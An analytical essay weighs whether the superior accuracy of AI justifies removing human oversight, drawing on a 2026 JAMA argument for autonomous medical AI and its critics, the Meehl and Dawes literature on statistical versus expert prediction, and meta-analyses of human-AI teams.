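# Does the Accuracy of Algorithms Justify Removing Human Oversight of Advanced AI?

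## The case for removing oversight on grounds of accuracy

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement that lets people check, correct, stop or redirect it. A doctor who approves each prescription that a program drafts exercises oversight, and so does a regulator who can order the program off the market. Most defenders of oversight see it as a safeguard against the system's mistakes. The accuracy argument holds that where AI alone scores higher than humans, and higher than humans reviewing AI, the reviewer is a source of mistakes and should be removed. The argument descends from work in psychology, where Paul Meehl published a comparison of clinicians with simple statistical rules in 1954. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived it.

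One of the bluntest recent versions comes from medicine. In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an opinion essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there, and the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. Their answer is that it probably will. They claim that generative AI already equals or beats licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks:

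- drawing out the medically relevant information from a patient
- establishing a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms)
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows the guidelines
- managing chronic disease

They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who is "in (or on) the loop" to catch the AI's errors will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

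### The evidence behind the JAMA article

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main studies the four authors rely on. In one, physicians compared AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, with other physicians across 159 simulated patient visits. The judges rated AMIE's questioning about the patient's complaint favourably 97% of the time, against 50% for the doctors. In another, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the right answer about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, at 19.1% lower cost per case. However, those physicians had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access they would normally have.

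The fourth study is a different kind of evidence, a 2023 randomised trial in real patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The task was narrow, and clinicians could measure the target.

The claim about reviewers rests on meta-analyses of human-AI combinations, in which a person and an AI produce one answer together. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, reports that GPT-4 alone reached a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using GPT-4 reached 76%. Emanuel and his co-authors offer two reasons for such results. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and overrule a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate. It appears in about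 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, the loss of proficiency that comes from relying on AI, which researchers have already documented among endoscopists.

Emanuel also alluded to an arithmetical reason in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. If an AI gets 999 of 1,000 cases right, a doctor who spots every error can correct only one. If the same doctor wrongly overrules the AI in two of the other 999 cases, there will be two errors instead of one. With an AI that gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, that doctor would correct 200 errors and introduce one or two. So the better the AI, the fewer errors a reviewer can correct, and the more easily a small rate of wrong overrulings outweighs those corrections.

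Emanuel conceded to Southwick that "only a few of these studies have been done in real-life clinical situations", which he attributed to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. He also admitted that nobody knows how often doctors misdiagnose, so the human baseline is uncertain. The article makes exceptions for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and for work that involves physical procedures. In a few recent studies, physicians still matched or beat AI. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes on medical AI, commented that the case for AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven" without real-world studies.

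According to epocrates, the authors discounted a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear AI advantage, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates replies that the models in the favourable studies are also out of date. That reply is weaker than it looks, because newer models can probably match an older model's successes and may not repeat its failures. The use of simulated cases is a bigger problem, and newer models do not fix it.

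Two of the four authors stand to gain from the article's conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the article's central claim entirely possible, answers that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That may be true, but it is no reason to discount the conflict of interest here. The conflict does not make the cited results wrong, but it gives readers a reason to check which studies the article omits.

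### The replies

Before the article came out, delegates at the 2026 annual meeting of the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of US doctors, adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and never an autonomous decision-maker, with physician oversight wherever it is used in patient care. After publication, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians "have to be in the loop" and that he did not think performing a diagnostic test was the practice of medicine. The AMA's framework of the same week, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), states that patients will still need judgment and accountability from physicians and that technology alone cannot supply them.

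Whyte could accept every score in the JAMA article and keep his position, because he thinks the doctor is there for something other than accuracy. It is therefore hard to refute the AMA's reply with more benchmarks, but the reply doesn't settle how much accuracy a patient should give up for these other goods.

Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, challenges the scores themselves. He writes that decades of work on hospital quality have taught doctors that better performance on a measurable process need not mean better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model that advised clinicians improved their documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure, the main clinical outcome. The trial supports Ranji on the gap between process and outcome, but the AI advised a human, so Emanuel could say that the trial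 tested exactly the arrangement he expects to fail.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, ranks AI-aided physicians as the best tier of care and AI alone as the "economy class" in his book *A Giant Leap*. His *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) includes a response by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who quote him as agreeing with their main premise that, given a curated set of facts, AI will often outperform doctors, and doctors may get in the way. Wachter questioned who would do the curating, since patients usually do not know which details matter. In an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, an AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case to it than when it received a prepared vignette.

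Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond that the laypeople in that study were relaying someone else's symptoms and could describe the worst headache of a patient's life as just a bad one, which a real patient would not do. They prefer a study by Zeltzer of 461 actual patient visits, in which an AI interviewed patients online and then recommended treatment. The physicians saw both the patient and the AI's advice, but their recommendations were still worse than the AI's. This is the best evidence for Emanuel and Baker-Butler's position because nobody cleaned up the cases beforehand, though the study compares recommendations rather than patient outcomes.

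A commenter on Prasad's essay takes Wachter's doubt further. In a vignette, an expert has already made sure the facts are correct, so a reviewing physician has none to correct and can only make the result worse. In a clinic, a wrong diagnosis from ten years ago may be repeated in every later note, and checking the facts may be the physician's main contribution. If so, studies that use prepared cases underestimate a reviewer's value by an unknown amount.

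Wachter also compares physicians to doormen. In the usual version of the analogy, a hotel replaces its doorman with an automatic door and learns too late what else he did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that nobody dies from keeping a doorman, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They accept that physicians may do things AI cannot, and ask whether those things outweigh the loss in accuracy from keeping physicians involved. If that is the question, the AI's greater accuracy is not enough on its own to justify removing them.

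### In, on and over the loop

The phrase "in (or on) the loop" in the JAMA article groups together two arrangements that differ a great deal in practice. Usage varies, but a human is commonly said to be in the loop when the AI's answer takes effect only after that person approves it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A third term, over the loop, usually means that people set the system's limits, study its results and decide whether it keeps running, without following individual cases.

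Oversight of insulin dosing can take any of these forms. A doctor may approve each dose, a nurse may monitor doses as they go out and stop an unusual one, or a clinic may set the permitted range and review monthly figures. The UpDoc system, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025, combines these forms. According to the physician Rajiva Gupta in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system gives patients dosing instructions but may withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help.

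Per-case review means that a person checks each AI decision and may override it before it takes effect (the human in the loop). System-level audit means that people examine a system's design and samples and totals of its decisions, and can change or stop the system (the human over the loop). Delegation, the opposite of per-case review, means that the system's decision takes effect without a person deciding the case.

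The comparison of GPT-4 alone with physicians using GPT-4 tested people who worked on each case. Its results apply only indirectly to monitors and hardly at all to auditors. An auditor who does not change individual answers cannot wrongly overrule a correct one, but a bad decision to change or stop the whole system could do more damage than any single override.

### Five premises

Someone who wants to get from the studies to the removal of human oversight needs more than the studies. Laid out in full, the accuracy argument has five premises:

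1. AI working alone scores higher than humans on many tasks.
2. On those tasks, human review lowers the AI's score.
3. The score captures what matters in the decision.
4. The work that people would delegate to advanced AI resembles those tasks.
5. Oversight exists to raise the accuracy of single decisions.

Experiments can directly support the first two premises, at least for a prediction task, which asks for a forecast of one defined outcome from a fixed set of data. Researchers need an outcome label, the recorded result against which they score each forecast. A diagnosis that a biopsy later confirms has such a label. "Managed this patient's diabetes well" has only proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the quality of care, and the third premise assumes that the proxies are good. Ranji's objection applies to this premise. A simpler objection is that the arithmetic of the 999 cases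 counted every error equally, so a reviewer who prevented one death but caused two needless blood tests would lower the score.

The argument depends on premise 4 only when its conclusion extends beyond the task that researchers tested, first from vignettes to clinics and then to other kinds of work.

The AMA rejects the fifth premise outright by appealing to accountability and trust, but per-case review may not provide either. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), an interview about Wachter's book, the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello raises the case of a physician who learns to trust an AI because it was right the last 20 times, misses its next error and gets sued. This physician can be blamed for the error but exercises very little control over the AI.

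### Three conclusions

People who cite the accuracy findings draw conclusions of very different strength from them, and much of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

The most modest proposal is to drop case-by-case review for one task where trials have shown that the AI does better alone. Insulin dosing is the obvious candidate. Gupta's "graded autonomy" comes close to this, since he would automate low-risk administrative work first and extend automation to clinical tasks only after testing and audit among Indian patients. The AMA's policy rules out even dropping review for a single task.

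A bolder conclusion is to drop per-case review across a profession's cognitive work. The JAMA paper leans toward this conclusion. Its thesis covers "cognitive medical functions" in general, and its five tasks together make up most of what an internist does apart from physical examination and conversation. In Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla and a co-author call for experiments with models of care that "put AI in control". Emanuel and Baker-Butler make a narrower claim in their September opinion piece for STAT, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026), and Baker-Butler also spoke to Southwick of "some tasks". On the fairest reading, they forecast the profession-wide conclusion but today defend only the one-task version. Wachter rejects the profession-wide conclusion. Prasad calls the forecast plausible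 and sees little point in arguing over it. The editorial *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in BMJ Digital Health & AI, calls for studies in live clinics before anyone answers the question in its title.

The boldest conclusion is to drop human oversight of general AI agents. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a payment account, instead of returning one answer for someone to use. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and the Khoslas do not draw this conclusion. They write about clinical care, and they object to having a doctor check each case. Emanuel wants more oversight of another kind, since he lists regulatory clearance and liability among the things that somebody has to settle before autonomous systems spread, and regulators who decide when a system may treat people are overseeing it.

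To use the medical findings against the oversight of agents, one would therefore need a reason to think that a score on diagnoses predicts how well an agent behaves over a long run of actions that nobody specified in advance. One would also need a reason to give up the power to stop the system as well as the habit of checking its answers. The JAMA paper provides neither.

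## Why statistical rules beat expert judgment, and on which tasks

The accuracy argument starts from the premise that AI alone scores higher than humans on many tasks, and evidence for a similar claim is almost a century old. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would commit another crime after release. He chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

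In a report of 1928 Burgess set this tally against the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, who had sorted prisoners into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. For the tally he drew the line at ten points. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the share of each forecaster's predictions that came true:

| Forecaster | "Will keep parole": correct | "Will violate parole": correct |
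|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist A | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist B | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% |

Some of the margins are small, and other accounts of the study report that the psychiatrists did slightly better on the men who kept parole. But the tally made a prediction for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists classed a sizeable share as uncertain, presumably the hard cases. Neither method identified violators well, and almost half of the men the tally marked as likely violators kept their parole.

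Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about a dozen more studies of this kind for *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). By "clinical" he meant any judgment that a specialist reaches informally, in any field. A "statistical" or "actuarial" prediction comes from a fixed rule based on how often things happened in the past. In one of his cases, described in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, counsellors who had interviewed 162 college freshmen and read their files predicted the students' grades no better than an equation with two variables.

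Meehl kept looking for counterexamples for the rest of his career and found very few. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons from research on human health and behaviour. The rule was substantially more accurate in 46% of them, the expert was in under 6% (eight comparisons), and the two were about equally accurate in the other 48%. On average the rules were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, rules were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of comparisons and experts in 6% to 16%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues did a similar analysis in 2006. In their strictest sample of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were roughly even and 10% favoured the expert. The average gain in accuracy from using the statistical method was 13%.

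The robust finding is that statistical rules seldom do worse than experts. In roughly half the comparisons the expert did just as well, so the claim that algorithms beat experts holds for at most the other half. When the two perform equally well, the rule still has the advantage on cost, because using a formula costs less than paying for an expert's time.

In some fields, rules and experts mostly tie. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), which looked at rules that help doctors decide whether a patient has a particular disease, found that the rules were rarely superior to the doctors' own judgment. Usually one of the two cleared more patients but also missed more disease. The review attributed this to different thresholds for how much evidence was needed to call a patient ill. Which threshold is better depends on the consequences of each kind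 of error, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

### Crude formulas

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, showed that statistical rules need little tuning to beat expert judgment. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared human judges with proper and improper linear models. A proper model gives each variable the weight that best fits past outcomes, while an improper one uses weights that somebody guessed, drew at random or set equal. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

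| Task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases, tested on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' first-year grades, judges from Illinois | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Students' first-year grades, judges from Oregon | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

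Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan chose the size of each weight at random but fixed its sign in advance, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They also put all the variables on a common scale, because adding a raw exam score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make no sense. Under those restrictions, even a formula with random weights matched or beat the average judge.

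Equal weights did better than fitted weights in three of the four rows because fitting needs data. Dawes cites work suggesting that a model needs 15 to 20 cases per variable before fitted weights become worth having. The personality-test study had 861 patients and 11 variables, about 78 cases for each, and there fitting won clearly. The grades study had 90 students and 10 variables, or nine cases for each. (The bottom row is the weakest evidence in the table, since the judges' .19 rests on only 23 students.)

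Moderate mistakes in the weights also do little damage. If X and Y are unrelated variables on the same scale, a formula that counts Y double (X + 2Y) and one that counts X double (2X + Y) produce results that correlate at .80. A formula that uses sensible variables and gets their direction right will therefore produce results close to those of the best formula.

Dawes's most famous formula predicted whether a couple was happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Among 42 couples, 28 of the 30 who called themselves happy made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more. Later samples gave similar results, though in one of them the partners rated their happiness after weeks of counting, and one woman decided to divorce because of the count. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, advises researchers to ask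 about happiness before the counting starts.

Dawes argues that experts do worse than simple arithmetic because people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. His clearest evidence comes from a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

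Statistical rules also benefit from consistency. Researchers have built formulas that imitate a particular judge, with weights inferred from that judge's past decisions. These formulas usually predict better than the judge does because they apply the judge's policy the same way every time. In the one published exception, 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies with 74% accuracy, compared with 72% for the formulas that imitated them, but a reanalysis with rescaled data reversed that result. Dawes added that the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone was 80% accurate.

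Statistical rules still need experts. Someone had to know that assets and liabilities were worth looking at, and Dawes says plainly that a formula of this kind cannot decide what to measure or which direction counts as good. He reports that when the Denver police wanted a new bullet in 1974, each side of the dispute hired ballistics experts to back its favourite. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet against those aims. They then combined the ratings with simple arithmetic, weighting the aims equally. The city adopted the bullet they found, which stopped an attacker more reliably than the standard one and was less likely to injure people.

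### Why scoring by averages favours the rule

Recht, who works on machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the pattern holds almost by definition. He argues, in a five-step derivation, that once everybody agrees to judge forecasters by their average score, the best possible forecast is a statistic.

1. Each person has a record x, the data available to the forecaster, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens (the parolee reoffends) and 0 if it does not. The forecaster gives a number p. A scoring function S(p, y), fixed in advance, gives the penalty for forecasting p when the outcome is y. The forecaster's result is the average penalty over all N people, and lower is better.
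2. Two people with the same record must get the same forecast, because the forecaster has nothing else to go on. The population therefore splits into groups, one for each record x, with n_x people in each group.
3. Let q_x be the share of a group for whom the event happened. The group's average penalty is then q_x × S(p, 1) + (1 − q_x) × S(p, 0). The overall result is the average of these group penalties, each weighted by the group's share of the population, n_x / N.
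4. The forecast for one group has no effect on the penalty of any other, so the forecaster can minimise each group's penalty separately. The best p for a group depends only on q_x and on the scoring function.
5. For the Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, the penalty is (p − y)². The group's average penalty works out as (p − q_x)² + q_x(1 − q_x). The second term is out of the forecaster's hands. The first is zero when p = q_x, so the best forecast is exactly the outcome rate.

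Suppose that 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. If forecasts are scored by squared error, a forecaster who gives every parolee a 0.3 chance of reoffending has an error of 0.49 for each one who reoffends and 0.09 for each one who does not, for a total of 21. An expert who answers yes or no is in effect forecasting 1 or 0, so each wrong answer adds 1 to the total and each right answer adds nothing. The expert must therefore make fewer than 21 mistakes to do better. Saying no to all 100 produces 30 mistakes. Naming 30 parolees on a hunch unrelated to who reoffends produces 42 on average, twice the total for the 0.3 forecast.

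The result of this contest depends on how it is scored. If only correct answers counted, the best policy would be to predict that nobody reoffends, which is right 70 times out of 100. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the metric determines the best action.

The derivation shows that nobody with the same data can beat the outcome rate, but it does not show that experts do worse. An expert could learn that men with this record reoffend about 30% of the time and predict 0.3. Studies have found that experts often fail to do this, though the ties in the meta-analyses suggest that they quite often come close. Recht's description of the contest as a rigged game seems a little strong.

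Recht computes q_x in hindsight, when all the outcomes are in, but in practice a forecaster has to estimate it from earlier cases. If the record is detailed enough, no two people share one, so each group has a single member and its outcome rate is either 0 or 1. The psychologist Gordon Allport made essentially this point in 1942, when he wrote that a delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending merely because 80% of such delinquents do. In his view, someone who knew all the causes would see that this particular delinquent was certain to reoffend or certain not to. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is as useless as the statistician's table, since both rest on what happened to other people. Hill's argument weakens the claim that experts escape the problem, but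 it doesn't settle how much detail to keep. Formulas like Dawes's help with that because they borrow information across records that are similar but not identical.

### The broken leg

The most stubborn objection to statistical rules is that they miss relevant facts that aren't in their data. Meehl himself supplied the standard example. An actuarial table puts the chance that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on a Friday at 90%, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who has seen his cast will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90% because it doesn't account for broken legs.

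Meehl accepted that experts might be able to spot such things, but he thought their forecasts should still be scored. Once an expert has turned the observation into a definite forecast, somebody can count how often forecasts of that sort come true. This is why he wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word". If the expert's departures from the table are right less often than the table is, we should ignore them, however sure the expert feels.

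Suppose an expert interviews all 100 parolees and flags 30 as likely to reoffend, and that 20 of these 30 do, along with 10 of the 70 others. With 10 false alarms and 10 misses, the expert scores 0.20, slightly better than the 0.21 from forecasting 0.3 for everyone. The expert's insight is real, but it is best used as an input to a calculation. A statistician can add the flag to the record as one more column and forecast two thirds for the flagged men and one seventh for the rest, which lowers the score to about 0.15.

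Meehl's reply is convincing when exceptions recur. Injuries often keep people at home, so a table could include a column for them. His reply works less well for an event with no precedent, because there are no earlier cases to count. Recht notes that the statistician has the same problem, so the lack of a table doesn't by itself show that the expert's guess is good. In such cases, we can't use the score to decide which of them to trust.

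People also react differently to errors made by formulas and errors made by experts. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious mistakes. As far as he knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who did better in a direct comparison. The clinicians made more mistakes, but theirs were harder to see. Judged by average accuracy, the hospital chose wrongly, but it could have kept the formula, let the staff overrule it when it seemed obviously wrong, and recorded how those cases turned out.

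Recht objects on different grounds that, for a person facing a parole board, the effect on the individual matters more than the effect on the average, and that a judge or family doctor may weigh benefits that no actuarial score records. This is a reason to doubt that the score measures the right thing, but it does not show that experts do better on that score.

### The conditions

Meehl never proposed to do away with clinicians. He thought them indispensable for open-ended questions and claimed superiority for statistics only on a bounded class of problems. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, keep a similar limit. They state as a "Golden Rule" that statistical rules are at least as reliable as experts when both use the same evidence, on problems of social prediction. (Their examples range wider than that: one formula predicted auction prices of mature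 Bordeaux better than professional wine tasters.) Put together with the derivation and with the practical problems that Recht lists, the conditions for expecting a rule to match or beat an expert are these:

- There are few possible outcomes. "Will this man reoffend?" qualifies. "What should we do for this family?" does not, unless somebody first boils it down to a short list of answers.
- The data are machine-readable. If a patient's tone of voice matters, somebody or something has to record it.
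- Both sides have the same data. A doctor who can examine the patient is in a different contest from a formula that gets only the chart, and Professor Glotz's leg belongs here.
- The population is stable. A rule built on past rates decays as people and circumstances change. Technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly for this reason, whereas some medical risk scores stay fixed for decades even though they go stale within years.
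- Outcome labels arrive promptly and are reliable. Dawes would have liked to predict which applicants would flourish over a whole career, but nobody had a good definition of flourishing, and the results would have taken 20 years to come in.
- People judge the forecasts by their average, over many cases.

Dawes considered whether rules might lose their advantage on important long-range outcomes, which researchers seldom study because they take so long. He answered that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that no one had given a reason why formulas' predictions should worsen faster than people's. This is a fair reply, but it is also a concession that nearly all the evidence comes from short-term outcomes that were easy to record, such as grades and diagnoses. The rules' good record is therefore weak evidence about tasks that fail the fifth condition. Bail decisions also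 have missing labels, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Experts may also do poorly on tasks that fail the checklist. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of firefighters and nurses, spent years trying to work out when expert intuition deserves trust. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, which they published in 2009, sets out two requirements. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict the outcome, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both requirements. Stock pickers and people who forecast politics many years ahead do not, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

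These requirements overlap heavily with the checklist, because a statistical rule and a person both need a stable environment and prompt feedback to learn. Where labels are slow or vague, the rule lacks good training data and the expert has learned from equally poor feedback. A weak rule is therefore not evidence for human judgment on such tasks, and anyone defending that judgment has to show that it works. The expert's advantage is most plausible where cues are regular and feedback is good but the data have never been recorded for a machine to use, as with a firefighter who notices that a floor is too hot. Kahneman and Klein thought that rules would do best at the extremes of predictability. In very noisy environments people miss weak patterns or apply them inconsistently, and in almost perfectly predictable ones their attention lapses.

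*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a notebook that the statistician Cosma Shalizi has kept up to date, records no known case in which clinicians reliably beat actuarial methods, but it also cites experiments in which people judge very well using quick rules of thumb. Shalizi lists several possible explanations for this apparent conflict, including that clinical judgment is about as good as a brain can do with limited time and information, and does not choose between them. If Kahneman and Klein are right, the two sets of experiments mostly sampled different environments.

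### How far AI has widened the range

Meehl's conditions were narrow partly because computers were limited. As late as 1986 he remarked that they could barely recognise printed characters. A language model can now read a whole medical record, including the free text that a clinician once had to convert into codes, so the condition that data be machine-readable excludes much less than it did.

Machine learning has also taken over some of the work that Dawes reserved for people. Given enough labelled scans, an image classifier learns which features are associated with disease. At first, these classifiers performed only roughly as well as health professionals. A meta-analysis from before the current generation of models found 14 studies that compared deep learning with health professionals. It estimated that the models detected 87.0% of diseased cases and the professionals 86.4%, and that the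 models correctly cleared 92.5% of healthy cases and the professionals 90.5%.

The restriction to a few outcomes has also loosened. In the comparison that the JAMA paper cites, OpenAI's o3 had to name a diagnosis for each complex case rather than pick from a short list, which is a far more open question than Burgess's. Its answers could still be scored because each case had a known final diagnosis.

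Forecasting world events is a harder test because the questions vary enormously and no table of past cases fits them. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers are not yet known, so models cannot have memorised them. It compares language models with the general public and with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In results published in October 2025, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The models had already passed the typical member of the public. A straight-line projection suggested that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a plausible range from the end of 2025 to early 2028. In the summer 2025 cup on Metaculus, a forecasting competition platform, a system built by the British start-up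 Mantic came eighth, ahead of most of the human entrants.

Models have improved a good deal since, so the remaining gap may be small or gone. If it is gone, AI would match the best human forecasters on questions where each side gathers its own information, which goes well beyond what Meehl compared. That would strongly support the premise that AI alone scores higher on many tasks, and extend it beyond parole and grades.

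But tournament organisers choose questions that meet the other conditions, such as "Will the central bank raise rates by December?" Each question has a small set of answers, a date by which the answer will be known, and a rule for deciding what happened. The Brier score then averages over hundreds of them. Better models do not add these features to tasks that lack them. However well a model reads the chart of a man with diabetes, heart failure and no one at home, there is no date by which the right way to look after him will be known.

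## What happens to accuracy when a human reviews the AI's answer

An AI that outscores the experts on a task still makes mistakes, and a person who checks its answers might catch some of them. Premise 2 of the accuracy argument is that this person will do more harm than good. The JAMA article bases this claim on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI did the same task. Many had several conditions, so together they produced 370 results. The paper compares these results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the scores, with a correction for small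 samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In the table, a positive number means that people working with the AI did better than the alternative named at the top of the column.

| Experiments | Results | Against humans alone | Against AI alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
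| Humans stronger alone | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
| Choosing an option or giving a number | 336 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | 34 | +0.52 | +1.07 | +0.19 |

The main result, −0.23 in the top row, means that an organisation would have done better, on average, by picking whichever of the human or the AI was stronger and letting it work alone. But the case for removing the human depends on the comparison with AI alone, where the overall figure is +0.30 in favour of the human and AI together, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Removing people from all of these tasks would not have improved performance on average and might have made it worse.

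The accuracy argument only concerns tasks where the AI is stronger, though, and on those tasks the combination did clearly worse than the AI alone (−0.53). So, at least in these experiments, premise 2 is right on average wherever premise 1 holds. Participants did much better with the AI's help than without it, but still not as well as the AI alone.

The effect of human review on accuracy can depend on how good the people are at the task. Ángel Cabrera and colleagues ran experiments on several tasks, keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at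 a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why reviewers help least on tasks where the AI outperforms them.

The effects also vary widely around the averages. An estimated 97.7% of the variation (the I² statistic) reflects real differences between results rather than chance. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1. If those effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, roughly four in ten arrangements of people and AI would beat both the people alone and the AI alone.

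Some of the spread comes from differences in the task and the type of AI. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the combination did much worse on yes-or-no answers (−0.53), while tasks with more categories averaged +0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The loss was −0.59 when the AI was a simple statistical model and only −0.02 when it used deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind current systems. Creating content went better than making decisions, which the paper attributes to a person being able to supply the idea for a picture or document and leave the routine parts to the AI. However, only 34 results cover content creation, and the +1.07 gain over AI alone reflects how weak the AIs of the time were at such work. Today's models might narrow that gain considerably.

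### The 2026 update

The obvious objection to the 2024 analysis was that it was out of date, since by 2026 almost nobody reviewed the output of a 2021 image classifier. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), responded in *AutoAnalysis* with a new analysis restricted to generative AI. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in a run dated 26 October. People working with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

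The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, while the comparison with humans alone uses 451 experiments. Most researchers who study generative AI never test the AI by itself, so their experiments can't show whether the human improved on the AI's answers. Eight of the 54 experiments were outliers, and without them the loss shrinks to −0.20.

The comparison that matters most for premise 2 is between the human-AI combination and the AI alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a secondary outcome and do not report a pooled figure for it. That figure should be roughly above −0.35, the combination's result against the better of the human and the AI, because the AI alone can never be better than the better of the two. The floor is only rough because the two comparisons may weight experiments differently. In 2024 the combination's result was −0.23 against the better of the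 two and +0.30 against the AI alone, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Whether the new figure is above zero depends on how many of the 54 experiments the AI won. The AI has probably won a growing share as models have improved, but that is a guess, which someone could check by counting.

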